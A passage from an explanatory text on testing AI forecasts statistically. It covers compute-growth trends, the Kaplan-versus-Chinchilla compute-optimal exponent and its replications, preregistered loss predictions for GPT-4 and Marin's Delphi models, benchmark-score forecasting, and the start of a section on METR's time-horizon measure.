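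Farmer and Lafond used a test against zero change to choose their sample. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly at the 10% level. The test covered each technology's whole history, including years that a forecaster would not yet have seen. This probably makes the hindcasts look somewhat better than real forecasts would have been, because the test was more likely to exclude technologies whose progress stalled or reversed. Nuclear power, which became more expensive, was among the 13.

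### The formula applied to OpenAI's trend

OpenAI published its calculations in enough detail to try the method on training compute. The table shows the largest training run in each year, in petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is about 10²⁰ operations). The figure for 2017 is AlexNet's compute multiplied by 300,000.

| Year | Largest run | Petaflop/s-days | Doublings since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
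| 2012 | AlexNet | 0.0054 | |
| 2013 | Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets | 0.0062 | 0.2 |
| 2014 | VGG | 0.098 | 4.0 |
| 2015 | DeepSpeech2 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| 2016 | Neural Machine Translation | 79 | 8.0 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 1,620 | 4.4 |

The average is 3.6 doublings a year, close to OpenAI's 3.5, but the yearly changes vary so much that K is 3.0 doublings. The standard error of the drift is 3.0 / √5, about 1.3. With only five changes, the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 7.4 doublings a year, so under this model the test narrowly fails to reject zero growth.

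For 2020, three years after AlphaGo Zero, the forecast is a rise of 10.9 doublings with a standard error of 2.2 × 3.0 = 6.6. The 95% band runs from a fall of 7 doublings to a rise of 29, or from about a hundredfold fall to a rise of several hundred million-fold. According to Sevilla and colleagues, GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a rise of 0.6 doublings. That is inside the band, but almost any other result would be too. Correcting for correlated shocks would widen the band further.

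The result depends heavily on K, which is poorly estimated from only five changes. The 95% interval for K runs from about 1.8 to 8.6 doublings. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also vary more from year to year, and they fitted this relationship in two ways. For growth as fast as OpenAI's, one fit gives a K of about 2.8 doublings, which puts GPT-3 an unremarkable 1.7 standard errors below the forecast. The other gives a K of about 1.4, which puts GPT-3 more than 3 standard errors below and would be strong evidence that the trend had broken.

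Both fits extrapolate far beyond the data behind them. The fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year, while compute in OpenAI's trend grew 11.5-fold a year. The method is also designed for costs, but training compute depends on both costs and spending. In exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond found that production seemed more likely than costs to depart from a steady exponential trend. A random walk also ignores known limits. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs accounted for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, the largest runs would reach that length around 2027.

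## The compute-optimal exponent from Kaplan to Chinchilla and after

A developer with a larger compute budget can train a bigger model, train it on more text, or do some of both. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. Here N is the number of *parameters*, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of *tokens*, the words and word fragments in the training text. On a fixed budget, doubling the model therefore halves the text. The model size that gives the lowest loss seems to grow as a power of the compute C:

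best N ∝ C^a and best D ∝ C^(1−a)

The exponent a determines how to split a growing compute budget between parameters and tokens. If a is 0.5, ten times the compute calls for 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens. If a is 0.73, it calls for 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the number of tokens per parameter stays the same if a is 0.5 and falls by a factor of 24 if a is 0.73.

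Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated the exponent a at about 0.73 and recommended training very large models on relatively little data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated it at about 0.5. To test their result, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but over four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task, scoring 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The comparison supports training smaller models on more text, but two models are too few to measure the exponent.

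### Three estimates tested against three values

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated the exponent a in three ways. First, they tracked each model's loss during training and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and fitted a parabola to each set of results to find the best size. Third, they fitted one formula for the loss to the final results of all the runs.

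| Method | Estimate of a (80% interval) | Against 0 | Against 0.5 | Against 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 (0.488 to 0.502) | Excluded | Contained | Excluded |
| Parabolas at equal compute | 0.49 (0.462 to 0.534) | Excluded | Contained | Excluded |
| Loss formula | 0.46 (0.454 to 0.455) | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

All three intervals exclude zero, but nobody had proposed that value, which would mean that the best model size doesn't grow as the budget increases. A zero exponent is more interesting for the best number of tokens per parameter, which changes as C^(1−2a). That exponent is zero when a is 0.5, so testing a against 0.5 is the same as testing whether this ratio stays constant.

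The exponent of 0.73 was a prediction published two years earlier, and every interval excludes it. The value of 0.5 is less clearly a prediction, because it is a round number close to the first two results. The third method also reused runs from the other two, which makes its disagreement with them more surprising. If its interval is taken at face value, the exponent is more than 100 standard errors below 0.5.

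The intervals run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of 100 refits, each to a random 80% of the data. A 95% interval would be about 1.5 times as wide. If the samples were drawn without replacement, any two of them also share most of their runs, so the refits scatter only half as much as the true sampling error. Correcting for both problems roughly triples the widths. The parabola interval becomes about 0.39 to 0.61, which still excludes 0.73. The third interval becomes about 0.453 to 0.456, which still excludes 0.5, so something else must explain why it is so narrow.

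### Refitting the loss formula

The third method assumes that

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too few tokens. To find the best split, substitute C/6N for D and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. At that point

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

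so a slightly larger model gains exactly as much from its extra parameters as it loses from the missing text. Solving for N gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), and therefore a = β/(α+β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 245 runs from a chart in the original paper, which showed each run as a coloured dot. The dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They dropped five runs that had very little text for their size and unusually high losses, and fitted the formula to the other 240.

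| Quantity | Published fit | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.456 | 0.513 (0.018) |

The refitted exponent has a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.55. The estimate is 0.7 standard errors from Chinchilla's 0.5 and 12 standard errors from Kaplan's 0.73, so the third method now agrees with the other two.

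Besiroglu and colleagues then tested all five published parameters at once, using them as the predicted values. They refitted the formula to 4,000 bootstrap samples to estimate how the errors in the parameters vary together. From this they calculated a chi-square statistic, the equivalent of a squared z for several quantities. The p-value was below 10⁻⁴⁸. The exact figure is unreliable because 4,000 samples are too few to estimate such a small probability, but the published parameters clearly do not fit the recovered data.

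When the parameters were tested one at a time, only E and β differed significantly from their published values. The joint test is much stronger because the errors in the estimates are correlated. An estimate of B that is too high usually comes with an estimate of β that is too high, and the two errors nearly cancel out. The published B of 411 is therefore only 1.3 standard errors from the refitted value, but the refit is inconsistent with the five published values taken together.

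### An interval that needed 600,000 experiments

The published interval for a was 0.001 wide. With a standard error of 0.018, an 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the published one would take 50² = 2,500 times as many runs as the 240 in the refit. That is 600,000 training runs, compared with the 400 to 500 that Hoffmann and colleagues probably had. (Without rounding the ratio up to 50, the answer is closer to 500,000.)

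The fault was in the *optimiser*, the program that searches for the best-fitting parameters. It improves its answer step by step and stops when further steps make too little difference. Hoffmann and colleagues had set it to minimise the average error over all runs instead of the sum. The average is hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before it reached the best fit. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead researchers, confirmed this after the first version of the replication came out.

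The same fault affected the interval. Each refit to a random sample also stopped early, close to where it had started, so the refits hardly differed from one another and their spread captured almost none of the sampling error. The published numbers contained a warning sign, because the estimate of 0.456 lay outside its own interval of 0.454 to 0.455.

The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the third term of the formula by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. Rounding caused most of the printed formula's poor fit, but the unrounded parameters still fitted significantly worse than the new ones.

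These errors affect how much data to plan for in a training run. At Chinchilla's scale, the published formula gives about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with 20, which is also roughly what the refit gives. For runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, however, Besiroglu and colleagues find that anything from 4 to 40 is consistent with their fit.

The new exponent also depends on which runs are included in the fit. When Besiroglu and colleagues kept the five unusual runs, they got an α of 0.345 and a β of 0.452. Their appendix reports an a of 0.512 for this fit, but those values of α and β imply 0.567. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, fitted the same formula to 217 Chinchilla runs below 10²¹ operations and got an a between 0.557 and 0.567, depending on how they measured the error of the fit. The values from 0.557 to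 0.567 all lie above the 95% interval around 0.513. Like Epoch AI's intervals for compute growth, that interval does not account for the choice of which data to include.

A cautious analyst could add a rough allowance for such choices. Excluding the faulty fit, analyses of the Chinchilla runs have given exponents from 0.49 to 0.567, with a standard deviation of about 0.035. Combining this with the sampling error of 0.018 gives a standard error of about 0.04 and an interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.59. Kaplan's 0.73 is still far outside this interval, but 0.55 is as plausible as 0.5. With an exponent of 0.55, the optimal number of tokens per parameter would halve over a thousandfold increase in compute.

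### From Kaplan's exponent to Hoffmann's in four steps

Sampling error cannot explain a gap between 0.73 and 0.5. To find the cause, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and then changed the procedure one step at a time. They used over 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text.

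Kaplan's runs gave an exponent of 0.88. The familiar 0.73 came from a later adjustment for training batch size, so Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted 0.88.

| Procedure (each row keeps the changes above it, except as noted) | OpenWebText2 (95% interval) | RefinedWeb (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.864 (0.82 to 0.90) | 0.835 (0.82 to 0.85) |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.699 (0.66 to 0.72) | 0.706 (0.69 to 0.72) |
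| Shorten the warm-up | 0.603 (0.57 to 0.63) | 0.602 (0.59 to 0.62) |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 (0.54 to 0.61) | 0.571 (0.56 to 0.59) |
| Tune the training settings for each size, without decay | 0.518 (0.49 to 0.54) | 0.497 (0.49 to 0.50) |

The last layer of a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Kaplan and colleagues left it out when they counted parameters and compute. This omission understated both by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. On logarithmic axes, the points for small models then move down as far as they move left, which tilts a line with a slope of 0.5 towards a slope of 1.

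The *learning rate* controls how much each training step changes the model, and developers usually raise it gradually during a warm-up period. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which could be longer than the entire best run on a small budget. Small models needed extra text to finish the warm-up, so the best amount of text looked too large for small budgets and seemed to grow too slowly as budgets increased.

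Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed a different setting, the schedule for gradually lowering the learning rate later in training. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every run. Matching the schedule to each run's length moved the exponent only from about 0.60 to 0.57. The last step brought it to about 0.5 without lowering the learning rate at all, mainly by correcting the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. Kaplan's batches were so large that the best small models were updated only a few hundred times during training.

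Each of the ten fits in the table is almost perfectly linear, with an R² of at least 0.993 and a fairly narrow interval, yet the intervals for the first three procedures do not overlap on either dataset. Resampling estimates how much an exponent would vary across other runs of the same kind, but not how a shorter warm-up would change it, because every resampled run had the long one. An interval covers only the errors that its model includes, so an analyst who checks whether it contains a predicted value is assuming that the other errors are small.

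The final agreement calls for caution because Porian and colleagues knew which exponent they were trying to reach and could stop making changes when they got there. They also tuned the settings for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is Hoffmann's ratio and might favour an exponent of 0.5. However, their own analysis suggests that this had little effect, and they tuned the settings on RefinedWeb alone but still got 0.518 on the other dataset. Each correction also has a justification that does not depend on the resulting exponent.

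Porian et al. also reproduced Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73 by keeping the tuned settings and restoring Kaplan's warm-up and counting method. They got 0.717, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.72. A strict consistency test would reject 0.73, but the gap of 0.013 is far too small to matter. At Chinchilla's budget, Kaplan's adjusted law recommends a model with about 800 billion parameters, while the law from Porian's last step comes within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

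### How the count of parameters changes the slope

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached part of the same explanation using simulations without random error. Kaplan's parameter count left out the *embedding* parameters, which link each token in the vocabulary to the model's internal numbers. Pearce and Song assumed Hoffmann's formula was true, generated artificial training curves from it, and analysed them with Kaplan's way of counting and range of model sizes. With the formula's published parameters, the fitted exponent was 0.74 and the true exponent was 0.46. With the refitted parameters, the fitted exponent was 0.78 and the true exponent was 0.51.

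The artificial data contained no noise, so all of the error was bias. Embeddings make up about half of a model with 20 million parameters but a negligible share of a very large one. Kaplan's count leaves them out, which makes the relationship between size and compute curved, so the slope of a fitted line depends on the range of sizes. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

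Kaplan's 0.73 and Hoffmann's 0.5 thus describe somewhat different quantities, but this explanation is incomplete. Porian and colleagues point out that the simulation reproduces the adjusted 0.73 and not the original 0.88, because it omits the effect of warm-up.

Some counting errors matter less. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the sizes of all 50 models in Hoffmann's paper differ by 3.6% to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same designs. They refitted the loss formula with three versions of the sizes and found no meaningful change.

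They then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying every size by the same factor barely changed α, because it moves all the points equally far on a logarithmic axis. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters had a large effect, because it changes small models proportionally much more than large ones. When they added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. If β stays near the refitted 0.366, a falls from about 0.65 to 0.43 across that range. Leaving out the embeddings is similar to subtracting a fixed number of parameters, and it raises a, as it did in Kaplan's study.

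### Parabolas that miss the minimum

Hoffmann's second method, which fits parabolas to runs of equal compute, has become the most popular of the three. Meta used it for Llama 3, and DeepSeek used it for its own models. Czech and colleagues tested it on noise-free data generated from known loss formulas. It recovered the exact answer only when α and β were equal and every set of model sizes was centred on the best size.

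The curve of loss against the logarithm of model size is only approximately a parabola. If α and β differ, one side is steeper than the other, and the fitted parabola's minimum lies slightly to one side of the true minimum. The shift is the same at every budget, so the exponent is correct but the whole line is too high or too low. With the published Chinchilla parameters and model sizes from one-sixteenth to 16 times the best, the error in the line's intercept was 4.1%. The fitted minima still lay exactly on a straight line, so an interval based on their scatter would have had zero width and missed the true line.

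A researcher has to guess the best model size for each budget before training anything, and if the guesses drift further from the best size as budgets grow, the exponent itself will be wrong. Czech and colleagues simulated runs that were centred on the best amount of text at the smallest budget but on three times the best amount at the largest. The parabolas then missed the optimum by different amounts at different budgets, which changed the slope of the line. The published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek all show signs of this drift, though Czech and colleagues could not work out how much it had affected each exponent.

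For Llama 3, the team compared the parabola method with a direct fit of the loss formula to data recovered from the published chart. At the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, the parabola method's estimate of the optimal amount of training text was about 60% higher than the formula's. If the loss formula is correct, training on that much text would waste about 6.5% of the compute, worth $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). The simulated drift alone accounted for only 0.2% waste, so most of the gap must come from other features of the real data. When the team removed badly centred runs and budgets where the curve was too flat to locate a minimum, the two methods nearly agreed.

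Analysts can use simulations like these to check an interval before comparing it with a predicted value. They generate data from a known formula, run the complete analysis many times, and count how often the 95% interval contains the true exponent. This could have revealed the optimiser that stopped early and the drifting parabolas. It would not have revealed the effect of Kaplan's warm-up, which arose while the models were training, so finding it required new training runs.

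### Different text and missing details

An estimate other than 0.5 may also be correct for its own data. Czech and colleagues list three exponents that DeepSeek obtained with the parabola method: 0.450 for an early version of its training text, 0.524 for a later version and 0.578 for OpenWebText2. DeepSeek attributed the differences to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 for OpenWebText2 and suspect that DeepSeek trained on some of it more than once, since the collection is small. No theory requires the exponent to be 0.5 for every kind of text, whereas Einstein's 1.75 arcseconds applied to any star at the Sun's edge. A new estimate that excludes 0.5 might therefore reflect different data, a different training method or an error in the fit.

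Readers often lack the information to tell these apart. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 scaling-law papers and found that 23 did not describe how the researchers had fitted the curve, the step that went wrong in Hoffmann's third estimate. Fifteen, including some of the same papers, did not explain how they had counted parameters or compute, and differences in that counting account for much of the gap between Kaplan and Hoffmann. Only 19 shared their analysis code. Li and colleagues propose a checklist that covers the formula, the training runs, the data taken from them and the fitting procedure, including the optimiser and its starting values.

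## Training losses predicted before the run

Most of the scaling laws above describe models that researchers had already trained. A harder test is to fit a law to small models, write down the loss it predicts for a much larger one, and only then train the larger model and measure its loss.

OpenAI reported a test of this kind for GPT-4 in 2023. It fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here C is the compute, b is negative, and c is the *floor*, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. A chart in its technical report shows GPT-4 almost exactly on the fitted curve.

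OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4's programs would pass the tests in HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The report charts only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. According to OpenAI, the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

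The report leaves out the model's size, compute and training data, the numerical values of the predicted and actual losses, and any interval around the forecast. Outsiders can see that the forecast was close, but they can't calculate a z-value or repeat the fit.

### Marin's forecast for Delphi

Marin, an open project that develops language models, published much more about its Delphi models in 2026. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the documentation for one of them, describes a training recipe, a set of models trained with it, and a scaling law that predicts the larger models from the smaller ones. Marin trained models of different sizes at each of several fixed compute budgets, starting at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. It fitted the scaling law without the best designs for 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations.

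The largest of these models has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. Marin registered a forecast of the model's final loss, and the actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. Training used about 300 times as much compute as the largest run used to fit the forecast.

In Delphi's recipe, the warm-up is always 10% of the run, which avoids the fixed-length warm-up that distorted Kaplan's exponent. The learning rate falls to zero over the last 20%. The recipe also lowers the peak learning rate as the amount of text grows, to about a fifth when going from the reference length of 2.5 billion tokens to 600 billion, before any other adjustments. If the small models had been badly tuned and the large one well tuned, the law would have extrapolated the small models' tuning errors too.

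### What an error of 0.2% means

The documentation gives the error as a percentage, without the predicted and observed losses. The Chinchilla formula, as refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, gives a rough idea of the scale. It was fitted to models trained on different text, but its optimum for 10²³ operations is about 29 billion parameters and 565 billion tokens, which is close to Delphi's design. The table compares two simple forecasts with the formula's loss at that budget, which stands in for the true result.

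| Forecast for 10²³ operations | Loss | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted formula, taken as the truth | 2.031 | none |
| No improvement on the best model at 3 × 10²⁰ | 2.419 | 19% too high |
| Power law without a floor, through the losses at 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ | 1.709 | 16% too low |

The forecast of no improvement corresponds to a zero-change test, and nobody who expected it to be right would use 300 times as much compute. Its error in the table is typical. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws using data on 485 published models. Assuming that the largest model in a family would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%, while the scaling laws typically achieved 4% at best. Many of those model families are older and were not designed for forecasting, but an error of 0.2% is still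 unusually small.

Relative error also makes any forecast of loss look better than it is, because most of the loss is floor. In the refitted formula, the floor is 1.817, or 89% of the final loss of 2.031. Only the remaining 0.214, the *excess loss*, depends on the model and its training data. A 10% error in the excess would be an error of only about 1% in the total. Similarly, a forecast of 23°C on a day that reaches 20°C is off by 15% in Celsius but only 1% in kelvins, which start at absolute zero.

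Comparing the error with the expected improvement avoids this. An error of 0.2% is about 0.004, and the formula predicts a drop of 0.389 between the two budgets, so the forecast missed by about 1% of the drop. The error is also equivalent to about 11% more or less compute, because the excess loss in this formula falls as C^−0.178. Measured this way, the forecast is still impressive for a 300-fold extrapolation.

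The hardest part of such a forecast is estimating the floor. Zhao and Ren (2026) explain in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further the forecast extends beyond the small runs, and that the floor adds an error of its own. Suppose two analysts fit curves through the same losses at 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations, but one sets the floor 0.06 (two standard errors) below the refitted value and the other sets it 0.06 above. They would forecast losses of 2.008 and 2.055 at 10²³ operations, more than 1% on either side of the true loss. To get within 0.2%, they would need to know the floor to within about 0.01.

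### Noise between random seeds

Two runs with the same design end with slightly different losses because they use different random *seeds*, which set the model's starting values and often the order of the training text. No forecast based on the design alone can predict this difference. Choshen and colleagues cite differences of up to 3.5% between random restarts, many times the error in Marin's forecast.

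If the standard deviation between seeds were 1%, even a perfect forecast would come within 0.2% of the result only 16% of the time. The share would be 68% if the standard deviation were 0.2%, and 95% if it were 0.1%. So either Delphi's losses vary much less between seeds than the extreme cases Choshen and colleagues cite, or Marin was lucky. The documentation does not give the standard deviation, but the release includes several seeds for the models kept out of the fit, so anyone can measure it.

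A single close forecast is also weak evidence about the method's accuracy. If forecast errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, one error of 0.2% gives a 95% interval of 0.09% to 6.4% for their standard deviation. Comparing the forecasts at 10²¹ and 10²² with the results would narrow the interval somewhat, but all three forecasts come from one fitted law, so their errors are probably related.

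### A loss below the forecast

Marin registered another forecast for a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. The compute was again 10²³ operations, enough for about a trillion tokens, and the predicted loss was 2.252. The run beat this figure, according to a one-line summary on Backlist, the site that carries Liang's post. The summary does not give the final loss, so the forecast error is unknown.

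A loss below the prediction is good for people who want to use the model, but it can still be evidence against the scaling law. The table shows four invented results, with an assumed combined standard error of 0.005 for the forecast and seed noise.

| Final loss | z against 2.252 | Two-sided test at the 5% level | Beat the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.237 | −3.0 | Rejects the forecast | Yes |
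| 2.249 | −0.6 | Does not reject it | Yes |
| 2.255 | 0.6 | Does not reject it | No |
| 2.267 | 3.0 | Rejects the forecast | No |

A final loss of 2.237 would be 0.015, or 0.7%, below the forecast. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by that much at this scale takes about 50% more compute. A developer who relied on a scaling law with that error might reject a good design because its forecast loss was too high.

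"Beating the forecast" is also a bad measure of accuracy. If the law were exactly right and the noise symmetric, the loss would fall below the forecast only half the time. If the forecast were 0.01 too high, the loss would fall below it 98% of the time. A team that wanted to announce a success could therefore register a pessimistic forecast.

A one-sided rule makes sense for a different claim, that the model is at least about as good as predicted. Marin could have allowed a margin of 0.01 and declared success if the data ruled out a true loss of 2.262 or more at the 5% level. With the same standard error, any final loss below about 2.254 would pass. Someone deciding whether to pay for the run might reasonably care only about that claim, but a pass would not show that the scaling law was accurate.

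### Five forecasts in particle physics

Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) published all the losses for a similar test in *Predict before you train*. Their models classify jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in an accelerator. They fitted Hoffmann's loss formula to 136 small models, with budgets of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, and then trained five larger ones.

| Parameters | Compute, relative to the largest budget in the fit | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
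|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5 times | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 times | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 times | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37 times | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 times | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

Uslu and colleagues emphasise that all five forecasts are within 1% of the measured loss. But the measured loss falls by only 3.5% from the smallest of these models to the largest, so a 1% error would be more than a quarter of the drop. Guessing 0.77 for every model would have been within 1% for three of the five.

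The law is less accurate at predicting the improvement from one model to the next. It predicted that the loss would fall by a total of 0.0240 across the five models, but the loss fell by 0.0276, so the prediction was 13% too small. Between the two smallest models, the loss fell by 0.0153, about twice the predicted 0.0075.

The forecasts look much better than an assumption of no improvement. The fitted law implies that the best model in the original set had a loss of about 0.84, which is 6% to 10% above the five measured losses. The law correctly predicted most of the drop from 0.84 to those losses.

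Percentage errors make this forecast look better than it is because the loss falls very slowly as the training data grow. Doubling the number of jets lowers the data term of the formula by only about 4%, so a forecast can have a small percentage error and still miss much of the change. A high floor is not the reason, since Uslu and colleagues made the forecasts with a floor of practically zero. They could not determine the floor, because values from 0 to about 0.2 fitted almost equally well.

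The small and large runs also differed in ways that could have shifted the errors. Uslu and colleagues tried several learning rates and up to three seeds for each small model and kept the best result, but they used one learning rate for all the large models. The small runs never repeated a jet, while the large runs went through the data about 2.8 times. The figure reported for the large runs is the loss on this training data, so it may be lower than the loss on jets the model had never seen.

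### How far small experiments can reach

Very small models are attractive for fitting these laws because training hundreds of them takes little compute. Many researchers have found the resulting laws unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute this mainly to poor tuning. They fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, no clear law appeared. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

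Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. A few trials are therefore more likely to find good settings for a large model than for a small one, which distorts the slope of the fitted line.

Lourie and colleagues warn against extrapolating too far, even after thorough tuning. They fitted several scaling laws, each to a separate sample of 128 runs. The laws agreed well near the data but diverged at larger scales because their estimates of the loss floor varied widely.

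Lourie and colleagues compared putting the layers that rescale a model's internal values before each main processing step ("pre-norm") with putting them after it ("post-norm"). Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes they tested. When they let each design have its own loss floor, the fitted curves crossed beyond those sizes and post-norm came out ahead, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they assumed a shared floor. They favour pre-norm because it did better where they had data and was easier to tune, and they give the extrapolated crossing little weight.

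### Forecasting benchmark scores

Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss, and the two don't always improve together. In the particle-physics study, the loss fell by 3.5% from the smallest of the five large models to the largest, but accuracy at recognising jets from top quarks barely changed, from 94.31% to 94.33%. A more sensitive measure did improve. With the classifier set to keep half of the top-quark jets, the smallest model wrongly accepted one in 616 of the other jets, while the largest accepted one in 651.

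Benchmark scores are often flat at first. A small model that guesses on a four-choice test scores about 25%, and it can become noticeably better at the task before its score moves. Marin therefore forecasts scores in two steps:

1. Use the scaling law to predict a smooth measure of performance, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
2. Convert that measure into a score with an S-shaped curve.

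Delphi models trained with fewer than about 10²¹ operations score near chance, so Marin can't use their scores to find where the curve starts to rise. It instead fits the curve to models from other developers, and applies this method to general knowledge (MMLU), coding (HumanEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K). This assumes that a Delphi model and a model trained on different data get the same score when their underlying performance is the same.

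The second step can magnify a small error from the first. Suppose accuracy on a four-choice test follows

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp[(task loss − 1) / 0.1])

where the task loss measures how little probability the model gives to correct answers. If the true task loss is 1.40, a forecast of 1.38 overstates accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. If it is 1.00, a forecast of 0.98 overstates accuracy by nearly 4 points, although the error in the loss is the same. Forecasts are therefore least reliable where scores are rising fastest.

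The developers of OLMo, an open family of language models, had earlier tried a two-step method on eight benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of small models and used the results to predict the scores of two larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On four benchmarks, the predictions were within 2 percentage points for both models. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. Scores on those four also varied a lot between neighbouring checkpoints (saved versions from the same training run), so part of the error was noise that no scaling law could predict.

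Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) note in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* that most work has predicted either loss or scores on tests such as multiple-choice questions, with less attention to tasks where the model has to write out an answer. They compare three scaling laws for predicting how often a model's written answers pass.

Researchers disagree about whether average loss is the right starting point for forecasting benchmark scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on the finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they trained on the same data. On several easy benchmarks, pre-norm and post-norm models followed the same trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging the loss over all tokens hides useful information and that no simple curve fits every benchmark. It proposes training a neural network to forecast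 scores from individual token losses.

The two positions are partly compatible. If the data stay fixed, a researcher can use loss to choose the better of two designs without knowing what score either will reach. Predicting the score is harder, and Lourie and colleagues cite their earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. They also accept that their approach fails when the training data change, because equal loss no longer implies equal capability.

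## METR's time horizon and the seven-month doubling time

Benchmark scores start near chance and stop at 100%, which leaves little room for testing a long-run trend. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, instead measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported in March 2025 that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace might have picked up in 2024. Researchers can test both rates against the horizons of later models.

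The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work unattended. METR (2026) corrects that misreading in a note by one of the researchers who devised the measure, and adds that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### From task results to a doubling time

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or two and the longest about 30 hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They estimated the length of any task that had no valid time.

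Each model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. The researchers then fitted a *logistic curve* to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

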